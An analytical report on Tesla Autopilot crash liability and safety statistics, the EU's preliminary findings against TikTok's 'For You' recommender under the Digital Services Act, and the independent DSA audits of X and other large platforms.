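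Tesla blames the crash on driver error, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*. It argued at trial that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. Its appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, and several groups filed briefs supporting it on 9 July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) objects that the verdict would require manufacturers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. With compensation of $43 million, that limit would reduce the punitive award to about $129 million.

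The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a jury which held the driver mainly responsible had no basis for punishing Tesla. This doesn't quite follow, because the jury's percentages divide responsibility for the crash, whereas punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla itself behaved. The foundation also argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, which would count against punitive damages if the judges accepted it.

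The jury treated the driver's negligence and the car's design as joint causes. This is a sensible way to think about any system with a human safeguard, because the safeguard is there for when something else goes wrong. However, this was a single jury's verdict on a 2019 car, and Tesla has since changed its Autopilot software.

### Whose job it is to expect inattention

Tesla's position on responsibility is well founded. The company warns on its website that FSD's features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous", and NHTSA agrees that a Level 2 driver remains fully responsible for driving. Drivers also do things that no manufacturer can entirely prevent. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reported one such case in July.

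Critics accept that drivers have this duty but argue that Tesla could predict that many would neglect it. NHTSA called the result "foreseeable misuse". A designer who knows that people will stop watching has to plan for it. No monitor is perfect, but NHTSA compared Tesla's system with other manufacturers' and found its checks weak.

Product names may make misuse more likely. NHTSA wrote that "Autopilot" suggests drivers are not in control, and noted that other companies prefer words like "assist" and "team". A California judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot was deceptive. In a separate class action over its self-driving promises, Tesla argues that there is no proof every buyer saw the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has also weakened the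 company's warnings. He told shareholders in November 2025 that "we almost feel comfortable allowing people to text and drive", though Tesla still did not allow it six months later.

### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla claims that cars using FSD travel seven times farther between crashes than the average American driver, or about 85% fewer crashes per mile. Its executives had earlier claimed they travel ten times farther. Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method, and ten called it misleading marketing.

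The largest error comes from counting crashes differently. Tesla counts its own crashes only if an airbag opened, but compares them with all crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, many of which are milder. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, recalculated the earlier tenfold claim using only airbag crashes for both groups and got a factor of about three. If the newer sevenfold claim shrinks in proportion, it falls to a factor of about 2.1, or 52% fewer crashes.

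Tesla's figures are too generous to FSD. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, so some of the apparent benefit of FSD comes from newer brakes, structures and warning systems. People use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer, and can switch it off when traffic gets difficult. Tesla doesn't count a crash against FSD if the driver switched it off more than five seconds beforehand, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Waymo's comparison also has faults, but it adjusts for location, and Waymo's cars can't hand difficult driving to a human driver.

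The figures also describe FSD and a human driver working together, so they do not measure how the software would perform alone. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that they had seen clips of drivers taking over at the last second when FSD failed to recognise pedestrians at crossings. If nobody was hit, each of those journeys adds to the miles without a crash. Counting them would be fair if Tesla claimed only that supervised FSD was safe, but the figures are poor support for letting drivers text while FSD is driving.

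FSD may still prevent crashes. A better test would compare similar Teslas with and without FSD, on similar roads, and count all their miles, including those driven by hand. Tesla has the data to do this. Correspondence in Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) shows that it instead presented its headline figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands. The Dutch regulator approved FSD in April 2026 after more than a year of testing and discussions. It said that it had relied on its own tests and had audited the data Tesla collected for them, but it did not disclose what Tesla had measured.

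American regulators do not collect mileage data either. In a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published in June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged NHTSA to require reporting of mileage, road type and the method behind any public safety claim. They also objected that Tesla routinely redacts details in its crash reports as confidential business information.

A fatal crash in New Jersey shows how little the public can learn about the role of driver assistance. On 22 August 2026, a Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 and killed Phillip Eastman, an oncoming driver. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, and press coverage did not mention driver assistance. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) states that Tesla's report to NHTSA lists the system as "Verified Engaged". Under the 30-second rule, that entry does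 not establish that the software was steering when the car left the road, or that it caused the crash. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three more crashes with the same kind of entry in November. Vehicle logs might show who was steering in each case and whether the driver had time to react, but the public cannot see them.

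## TikTok's recommendation feed and repeated harmful content

TikTok opens on its "For You" feed, an endless series of short videos picked for each user by a recommender system, the software that platforms use to choose and order what people see. A feed may harm someone through hundreds of videos over several weeks, even if each video follows TikTok's rules. Such harm is harder to trace to a particular time and place than the harm from a Tesla crash. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, announced its preliminary view that TikTok had neither properly assessed the risk of such harm nor done enough to reduce it. TikTok disputes the findings.

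### How watching turns into more of the same

TikTok bases its recommendations largely on engagement, meaning what people do with the videos they see, such as watching or liking them. A typical system of this kind estimates how long a user would watch each candidate video and how likely she is to like it, then puts the highest-scoring videos first. It records what she does and uses those records to make its next estimates.

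Users influence TikTok's recommendations by what they watch, even if they never press a button. In the experiments with simulated accounts in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), watching affected recommendations more than any other action, and accounts could reach niche subjects just by watching some videos for longer. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites research in which TikTok amplified videos matching a user's interests, often within 200 recommendations. The median user, who watches about 90 videos a day, would see that many in a little over two days.

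A simplified example shows how a mild tendency can take over a feed. Suppose that 2% of a new user's videos are about strict dieting, and that she watches them for 1.5 times as long as the others. The software then gives each subject a share of the next batch in proportion to the time she spent on it in the last. If $x_t$ is the share of dieting videos in batch $t$, then

$$\frac{x_{t+1}}{1-x_{t+1}} = 1.5 \times \frac{x_t}{1-x_t}.$$

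Dieting videos make up 13% of her feed after five batches, 54% after ten and 90% after fifteen, even though she has not liked any of them and her interest has not grown. If she presses "not interested" and the software halves the odds on the left of the equation, her viewing habits will undo the correction in fewer than two batches. TikTok's real system is far more complicated and has safeguards against repetition, but viewing habits push its recommendations in the same direction.

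Viewing time can be a poor proxy for what people want. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may watch a dieting video to the end because it upsets her, and the software records the same viewing time as it would for a user who enjoyed it.

Moderators usually check whether each video breaks the rules, which tells them little about the effect of seeing fifty like it. One clip of what a stranger ate today is harmless to most people, but fifty in an evening, all showing very small meals, could persuade a teenager that everybody eats that little. The Molly Rose Foundation (2025), a British suicide prevention charity, uses the term "cumulative harm" for the risks that arise when platforms recommend large volumes of harmful content to children over time.

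### The duties in Articles 34 and 35

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. It places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In *Measuring Risk*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) set out the two DSA articles most relevant here.

Article 34 requires these companies to assess "systemic risks" every year in four categories: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic debate, elections and public security; and harm to public health and minors, including people's physical and mental wellbeing. They must consider how the design of their recommender systems affects each risk. Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures tailored to the risks they identify, which can include changes to the service's design, default settings or recommender. The University of Luxembourg's *TikTok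 under the DSA* (2026) points out that the duty therefore goes well beyond taking down illegal posts.

The arrangement resembles a safety case. The company names the hazards, describes its safeguards and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a regulator can then challenge the argument. Article 37 adds a yearly audit by an outside firm. The law firm Slaughter and May objects that the two articles rely on self-incrimination, because they make a company explain why its product is dangerous and then let the Commission decide whether it has done enough. This is not a strong objection by itself, since engineers in hazardous industries have to do much the same. Slaughter and May's complaint that the law does not clearly describe the risks is stronger. Neither article sets a limit on how many similar videos can appear in a row, so it is hard for TikTok to know in advance whether it complies.

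### The Commission's preliminary findings

The Commission opened its proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reported that officials said they had obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and examined some 20,000 videos, with advice from specialists in mental health and system design. They said they deliberately focused on videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including "what I eat in a day" clips and a dieting trend called SkinnyTok.

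The European Commission's main complaint in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* is that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, creating what the Commission calls a "rabbit hole". The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok did not adequately assess how its recommender could lead people into rabbit holes, and that TikTok's safeguards were not effective. Officials said that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed did not work, that refreshing it helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

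Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make its controls easier to find and test the system regularly. In the dieting example, ignoring viewing time would stop the drift, because the user never pressed anything. It would do less for a user who presses "like" on every dieting video she sees. It would also leave TikTok with little information about the many people who only watch, and their feeds might fill with whatever is generally popular. That trade-off may be worthwhile for teenagers, but it would be better to test the change on some users before adopting it.

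TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort how its platform works, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). It also said it gives people "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. Its statement included no figures on repetition.

The Commission has not published the evidence outsiders would need to judge between them. Officials said they were keeping their test methods secret so that platforms could not game the tests. This is a fair reason to hide the details of the test accounts, but the Commission could publish the results, such as how often similar videos appeared before and after a user pressed "not interested".

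The Commission has not made a final decision. TikTok can inspect the file and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Earlier cases mentioned in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) suggest that an appeal could add a year or more. TikTok is also contesting a preliminary finding from February 2026 about addictive features such as infinite scroll. It received another on 24 July about the safety of minors' accounts, which the Maltese data protection authority describes in *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (IDPC, 2026).

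### The argument in TikTok's risk report

TikTok had recognised the problem before the Commission announced its findings. Amnesty International's *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young People's Mental Health* (2025) quotes the company's 2024 risk assessment. In it, TikTok accepted that "concentrated content" about extreme dieting and body image might affect wellbeing, particularly among younger users, even when the videos broke no rules.

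The 2025 assessment contains a fuller argument, which Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, works through in detail. In the form of a safety case, it looks roughly like this:

- Claim: after safeguards, the residual risk from "online engagement" is Medium.
  - Starting point: harm is Likely and its severity is Medium-High, so the risk before safeguards is Medium-High.
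  - Main safeguard against repetition: "dispersion" models, which are meant to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that are permitted but could become a problem if somebody sees them repeatedly.
  - Other safeguards: content rules, keyword filters and tools for managing screen time.
  - Evidence: the number of rule-breaking videos removed and the number of people using the filters.

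Several parts of this argument are weak. TikTok gives a single set of ratings, for adults and children aged 13 to 17 together, to a category that also includes excessive use, comparing oneself with others and dangerous challenges, so a reader cannot work out how risky TikTok thinks repetition is for a 14-year-old. TikTok also does not disclose how much repetition the dispersion models allow, saying only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". Without that figure, nobody outside the company can check whether the models meet their target.

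The evidence on repeated exposure is weaker still. Between July 2024 and March 2025, TikTok responded to user reports by removing 20,766 videos under its policy on suicide and self-harm and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges. These numbers have some bearing on the overall rating because dangerous challenges belong to the same category, but they are a poor proxy for repeated exposure.

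The number of videos removed doesn't measure whether TikTok's dispersion models work, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok permits. The models could fail without changing the number of removals.

It is also unclear whether a high number of removals is good or bad. Removals could rise because moderators have improved, users are reporting more, or people are uploading more harmful videos. TikTok counts removed videos rather than their viewers, so the total does not show whether a video reached nobody or a million people, or whether one child saw hundreds of harmful videos.

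By March 2025, 2,619,937 people in the EU had used TikTok's filters to block keywords or hashtags. That would be less than 6% of its EU users even if it had only 45 million a month, the minimum for the EU's largest class of platforms. Wider use would still not show that the filters worked, since a teenager can filter out one slang word for dieting and receive the same videos under another.

YouTube has drawn the same complaint as TikTok. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) criticised Google for listing YouTube's break reminders without explaining how it had evaluated them.

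TikTok has measured how its screen-time tools affect users, so it could surely count how many dieting videos it shows to each teenager. Chapman and Steinberg reviewed documents from American lawsuits and found that the company had tested these tools on groups of users and tracked the effect in minutes. Its management was willing to accept a fall of up to 5% in the time that minors and excessive users spent on the app. For the heaviest-using tenth of teenagers, who spent about four hours a day on it, that is 12 minutes. The documents come largely from the plaintiffs' side, some are several years old, and they concern time spent on the app rather than repeated content.

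### Measuring repetition directly

A better measure would count people and the sequences they see. TikTok could define a set of sensitive themes, such as dieting, self-harm and hopelessness, and then report

$$R = \frac{\text{user-days on which over 20\% of videos share one sensitive theme}}{\text{all user-days}},$$

where a user-day is one person's viewing on one day. The 20% threshold is only an example, and clinicians should help choose the real one. An average would not do the same job. Here are two feeds in which people watch 90 videos a day and every video obeys the rules:

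| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who see dieting videos | Everybody | 3% |
| Dieting videos a day for each of them | 1.8 on average | 60 |
| Average across all users | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Videos removed | 0 | 0 |
| $R$ | Close to 0% | 3% |

With 45 million users, the 3% in Feed B would be 1.35 million people. Neither the average nor the removals would reveal them. TikTok should report $R$ separately for each age group, along with how many days in a row people stay above the threshold. It should also publish the rest of the distribution, because a company required to keep people below 20% may leave them at 19%.

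The measure relies on software to classify each video by theme, and a video that helps someone recover from an eating disorder can look very much like one that encourages it. If TikTok spread both kinds out equally among other videos, it could deprive people of support. Outside researchers would need to check a sample of the software's labels, since TikTok could improve its score by defining the themes narrowly.

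To learn whether dispersion works, TikTok would then have to compare $R$ with and without it. It appears to have had a suitable control group. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had excluded a control group of about 10% of its users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who took his own life in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case cannot establish whether the changes would have saved him, but it does show what is wrong with testing a safeguard by withholding it from children whom the company has reason to think it would protect. A more defensible trial would give everyone the existing safeguard, give a random half a stronger one, and end early if the difference became clear.

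### Simulated accounts

Researchers outside TikTok can study its feed with a behavioural audit, in which they give a system controlled inputs, often from simulated users, and record its outputs. They open new accounts, program each to behave in a fixed way, and record every video it receives. If two accounts differ only in how long they watch videos about sadness, that difference in watch time probably explains any large and consistent difference between their feeds.

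*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026) used this design with 30 new accounts. Some began by looking for help with mental health. Each account then engaged with videos on the subject, avoided them or watched passively. None liked or followed anything, so from then on the accounts differed only in how they divided their viewing time. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, identified the relevant videos as they appeared. The researchers sorted these into potentially supportive videos, such as professional advice, and potentially harmful ones, which might spread false information or worsen distress.

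The 30 accounts are split across three ways of behaving and at least two ways of starting, so each combination has about five. That is enough to notice a dramatic change in a feed but too few to measure a modest one precisely. The model's mistakes also affect the results, because it determines both what the accounts watch and what the researchers count. If it keeps missing a certain kind of sad video, the accounts will not linger on those videos, and TikTok will not learn to recommend them.

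Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) reports a simpler test in France. Amnesty set up teenage accounts to show an interest in sadness or mental health, and within an hour of scrolling TikTok was recommending depressive videos to them. Within three to four hours, the accounts had received videos that romanticised suicide or in which young people spoke of ending their lives. Amnesty was campaigning against TikTok's design at the time. The test is good evidence that a feed can become dangerous in one evening, but it cannot show how many French teenagers this happens to, because no one knows how many behave as the accounts did.

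Audits also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* concludes that earlier results reproduce poorly and stay valid only for a short time, as one would expect when TikTok keeps changing its system. According to *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), some studies found that recommenders pushed users towards more extreme content, while others found a rapid return to mainstream videos. A regulator would do better to repeat one test every month than to rely on a single large test.

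*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) introduces a technique well suited to the dispute over TikTok's "not interested" button. The researchers clone a simulated account so that several copies start with the same history, then use a different control on each. This makes it much easier to attribute any later differences between the copies to the controls. If TikTok believes the Commission is wrong about the button, it could invite an independent team to run this test and publish the results.

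### Donated histories

Researchers can also study the viewing histories of real users, which record behaviour that simulated users lack. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them, and some will share their viewing history with researchers. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) used such histories to infer how long people had watched most of the videos.

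*Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) used this method to compare people's self-reports with their activity on TikTok. The researchers surveyed 1,590 users, classed 27% of them as highly likely to be addicted, and invited them all to donate their data. Only 430 signed up, and 203 of those never returned, which left 227, or 14% of the original group. The researchers suspect that privacy worries put people off. Those who remained may differ from the rest in ways that matter here, since a teenager who watches videos about self-harm at night, for example, has a good reason not to share their viewing history. TikTok also provided only the last 180 days of viewing, so the researchers could not see how a long-standing user's feed first developed.

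Griffiths and colleagues came closer to studying repetition. *Tick-Tock, the Time Has Come* describes how their participants, who had received more than a million videos between them, downloaded their own data over one month. Those with eating disorders received disproportionately more videos about appearance, dieting and exercise, and more that promoted eating disorders, regardless of which videos they had explicitly liked. The review *TikTok and Eating Disorders* takes this as a sign that the feed may reinforce their vulnerability.

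That is plausible, and the small role of likes is consistent with viewing time being the stronger signal. But people with an eating disorder probably watch dieting videos for longer anyway, which would produce the same difference even if the videos did them no harm. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow people from before they became ill, or change what some of them see.

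### From exposure to harm

Audits and donated histories measure exposure, while some of the evidence on harm comes from interviews. In *'Falling down the rabbit hole'*, young people in Britain who had experienced eating disorders said that TikTok's feed could make their symptoms worse and draw them into an echo chamber. These accounts are a good reason to investigate, but they cannot show how ill the same people would have been with a different feed or without one.

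A field experiment can answer that kind of question because it assigns feeds to people at random. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published one in *Science* in 2025. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, they recruited 1,256 users of the social network X, who installed a browser extension that did not need X's cooperation. For ten days, the extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms, and moved them down the feed for some people and up for others. Participants then rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were about two points warmer than people with a comparable unaltered feed, and those who had seen more were about two points colder.

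The experiment is strong evidence that the order of a feed can change how people feel, which no audit of TikTok has established. It also shows that outside researchers can alter a ranking safely and with consent. But the participants were volunteers using X in a browser, whereas most people watch TikTok in a phone app, which a browser extension cannot rearrange. The posts were about politics, and the main outcome was attitude towards a political party. A two-point change on that scale is very weak evidence of whether a month of dieting videos would make a vulnerable 15-year-old ill.

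A trial would also need to be very large. Suppose the hypothetical app raises the yearly rate of a disorder from 1 to 1.1 in 1,000. At the lower rate, 1,256 participants would have an average of only about 0.03 new cases in ten days. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, a trial would need to observe about 1.6 million people in each of two groups for a full year. No university could recruit that many people, but a platform with 45 million users could run the trial with about 7% of them, if it compared its existing safeguards with stronger ones and found a lawful way to learn who had become ill.

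## Independent audits of X and other large platforms

The Digital Services Act also requires an outside firm to audit TikTok every year. Holznagel noted in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that the accounting firm KPMG left the duties to assess and reduce risks out of its 2024 audit because the Commission was already investigating TikTok over them. Those duties mattered most for the "For You" feed. Auditors of several other platforms have also left them out. The social network X replaced an auditor that gave an opinion on those duties with one that did not.

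### What Article 37 requires

Under Article 37, the largest platforms and search engines must commission and pay for the audit themselves. Zornetta (2026) explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that the audit covers all the company's obligations under the law's third chapter, from providing a working contact page to assessing systemic risks, and any promises it has made under voluntary codes of conduct. The auditor must reach "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence based on sufficient evidence.

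The auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous twelve months, must not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and must not charge a fee that depends on the result. These rules remove some conflicts of interest, but the platform still chooses which auditor to hire the next year.

For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the opinion is anything but positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to report what it will do about them. It can reject a recommendation, but it has to justify this and show how it will comply by other means. A negative opinion does not bring a fine by itself. The Commission receives the report but bases its penalties on its own legal findings, according to Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for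 systemic risk enforcement?*

### Techniques made for ledgers

Nearly all the first auditors worked to ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, list the five ways of gathering evidence that these auditors took over from financial practice. The examples here are illustrations:

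- Inspection means examining records, policies, code or settings, such as the document in which a platform scores its risks.
- Observation means watching somebody carry out a procedure, such as a moderator handling a complaint.
- Inquiry means asking people who should know, usually managers.
- Confirmation means getting corroboration from a third party, such as an advertiser who should have received a notice.
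- Re-performance means carrying out the procedure independently, such as reporting an illegal post and waiting for the acknowledgement.

Suppose a company requires a second signature on every invoice. Because the invoices are kept on file, an auditor can pick 300 of the year's invoices at random in December. If all 300 have the signature, the auditor can use the rule of three to conclude, with 95% confidence, that less than about 1% of the year's invoices lack it.

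A recommender has no comparable record of what it would have shown people if they had pressed a different button, and it changes as it learns and as engineers alter it. Suppose a platform updates its recommender every week, and each update has a 5% chance of breaking the "not interested" button until the next one. Over a year, the button would have a 93% chance of failing for at least a week, but an auditor who tested it on a single day would have a 95% chance of finding it working.

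In its audit of TikTok, KPMG reported that it could not get enough evidence that the options for changing recommendations had worked properly throughout the audit period.

### X and its two auditors

X chose the consultancy FTI Consulting for its first audit. FTI assessed X's risk management even though the Commission had opened an investigation into it in December 2023. FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) concluded that X's risk assessment was not rigorous enough and that its safeguards were ineffective in reducing systemic risks. X had not fully assessed each of its recommender systems. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X counted this policy only as a safeguard, and FTI wanted it to consider whether leaving those posts up also created risks.

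The only measure FTI could find of whether X's controls worked was the volume of forbidden content that X's systems had missed and users had reported. This is a weak proxy, because it also falls when users give up reporting.

In its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), X accepted some of FTI's advice. For example, it repaired a faulty route to the forms for reporting illegal content. But it refused to carry out the recommendations on analysing and reducing systemic risks, and two more on its public archive of advertisements. X argued that the meaning of the relevant articles was uncertain and that the Commission might contradict FTI, so it would wait for the Commission's decision.

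X had some reason to wait on questions of legal interpretation, but finding out whether safeguards work seems useful under any plausible reading of the law. X wrote "Not applicable" in the space for alternative measures. It argued more convincingly against FTI's call for strong age checks, saying that the law does not require platforms to collect extra personal data to establish whether a user is a minor, and that Commission guidelines were on the way.

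X hired BDO, another accounting firm, for the second audit. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 obligations. BDO reached a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on 51 and did not test ten that the Commission was investigating. For the other 14, X had reported no relevant cases during the ten-month period, so BDO examined only the design of the procedures. One of the 14 is the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It would be surprising if a platform of X's size had no such users in ten months, and an auditor could have checked by sampling accounts.

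| | FTI Consulting, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing what drives systemic risks (34.2) | Negative | Not tested |
| Reducing systemic risks (35.1) | Negative | Not tested |
| Advertising archive (39.1) | Positive with comments | Not tested |
| Overall opinion | Negative | Negative |
| Reason for the overall opinion | Failure to comply | Ten obligations not tested |

Both overall opinions are "negative", but they mean very different things. BDO wrote that its opinion would have been "positive with comments" if not for the ten untested obligations.

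Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU audit rules periodically require it, so the switch alone does not show that X sought a more lenient opinion. But as Albert points out, X could expect BDO to withhold its conclusions, because BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to do so.

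FTI's audit was not very accurate either. It found that X's advertising archive contained the required information and, according to Zornetta, concluded that X complied with its duty to give outside researchers access to public data. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million over its archive, researcher access and blue checkmarks. X had relied on the audit in its defence, and the Commission's decision, which a committee of the US House of Representatives published in 2026, has a section on X's claim about the audit's conclusions. X intends to challenge the fine in court, according to the Irish Examiner's *Irish arm of Elon Musk's X records loss of €240.5m* (2026).

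### Should auditors wait for the Commission?

The European Contact Group, an industry group whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors in many cases to withhold a conclusion on any duty that the Commission is investigating. In the first round of audits, auditors issued such "disclaimers of opinion" on risk management for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress.

Their stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. BDO added that it could not design proper tests without knowing the basis for the proceedings. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. That fear is understandable, given what happened to FTI's conclusions on the advertising archive.

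Holznagel objects that nothing in Article 37 explicitly allows an auditor to skip a duty under investigation, and argues that an audit is especially valuable where a regulator already suspects a breach. The auditors also did not complain that the companies had obstructed them. EY, for instance, wrote that Facebook's owner, Meta, had cooperated fully.

The possibility of unseen evidence is a fair reason for an auditor to withhold a clean opinion, but it does not justify skipping the tests and hardly weakens a negative finding. If a company cannot show that it measures whether its safeguards work, the Commission's files are unlikely to contain the missing measurements. FTI handled the risk of a conflict more sensibly by stating that its report did not prejudge any official proceedings.

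The wait can also last years. The Commission opened a case against TikTok in February 2024 but did not reach preliminary findings on addictive design until February 2026, or on repeated harmful content until November 2026. An auditor that followed the group's advice could have withheld its opinion in three successive rounds, and appeals could add more rounds.

### What the first two rounds found

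KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the results of both rounds. KPMG audits some of these platforms itself, so it has an interest in the system appearing to work well.

In the first round, 16 of the 19 overall opinions were negative, as were 19 of 23 in the second. The adult site Stripchat received the only fully positive opinion and Snapchat the only "positive with comments", while Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Yet 79% of the second round's conclusions on individual duties were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative.

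The two sets of numbers are compatible because one failure is enough to make the overall opinion negative. If a platform has 75 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each, its chance of passing them all is $0.94^{75}$, or about 1%. Even with a 1% chance of failing each, it would receive a negative opinion more often than not. Real failures cluster in certain companies, but the calculation explains why the overall opinion is so uninformative. A platform that sends its notices late gets the same negative opinion as one that has not assessed its recommender. Late or incomplete notices are the most common failure. Platforms must promptly tell people what happened to their report and how to contest the decision, and 43% of the second-round conclusions on this duty were negative.

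The share of negative conclusions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6% between the rounds. Some of this is probably real improvement, but KPMG's percentages exclude conclusions that auditors withheld. When BDO declined to test the duties on which FTI had failed X, X's negative results were dropped from the calculation without X having to change anything.

On risk management, auditors seldom reached a negative conclusion, but on three of the four duties they gave far fewer plain positives than the 79% average and attached comments much more often. These are the second-round results:

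| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (34.1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider what drives them, including recommenders (34.2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the supporting documents (34.3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Reduce the risks (35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

In the first round, X was the only company with a negative conclusion on any of these duties.

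A positive conclusion in these audits usually means that the company had the required documentation. Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a company had a documented process, had linked each risk to a safeguard, and had policies that matched the law's formal requirements. The auditors of Waymo's safety case programme likewise examined how the company managed its safety arguments, so their audit did not establish whether its targets were strict enough.

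EY's report on YouTube limits its scope further. Holznagel points to a passage in which EY declines to give any opinion or assurance about how YouTube's algorithms are designed, run or monitored. KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording. A reader who sees a positive conclusion on YouTube's risk assessment could easily assume that someone had checked whether its recommendations were safe, but EY expressly gave no assurance of that.

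The companies also largely defined the standards. EY agreed with Meta that it would give no opinions on legal interpretation and left Meta to define ambiguous terms. For example, the law requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, and Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, which leads to a 24-hour block. Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation, whom Zornetta quotes, compares this to companies providing the "answer key against which auditors will grade their homework".

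### The same duty, tested differently

Solarova and colleagues compared in detail four first-round audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They chose three duties that depend on how algorithms behave and recorded the evidence each auditor cited.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change their recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after a change | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not establish that it worked throughout the period |
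| Show minors no advertisements based on profiling | Said the sorting of minors and adults was reasonably accurate, but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users stated | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors |
| Target no advertisements using sensitive data | Checked which targeting options advertisers could select | Relied on a contract that made others responsible for the data | Tested whether forbidden keywords blocked an advertisement |

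EY tested the same duty differently on YouTube and Facebook, so methods vary within an audit firm as well as between firms. Facebook would pass the test EY described even if a user found the option, switched it on and saw no change in the feed. TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while other platforms passed on thinner or unexplained evidence. If this pattern persists, platforms will have good reason to prefer auditors who disclose less about what they could not check.

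The comparison is small and used only the public versions of the reports, so EY may have done more than it described. The researchers also favour behavioural audits, which they propose adding to conventional ones.

To illustrate the idea, they describe a test of advertising to minors that they have not run. Researchers would create two sets of simulated users, one aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, sexes and countries. Each account would watch videos on its assigned interest, such as gaming or fitness, for up to an hour a day over 20 days. The researchers would count the advertisements that matched the interest. If minors did not receive significantly fewer matching advertisements than adults, the researchers would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

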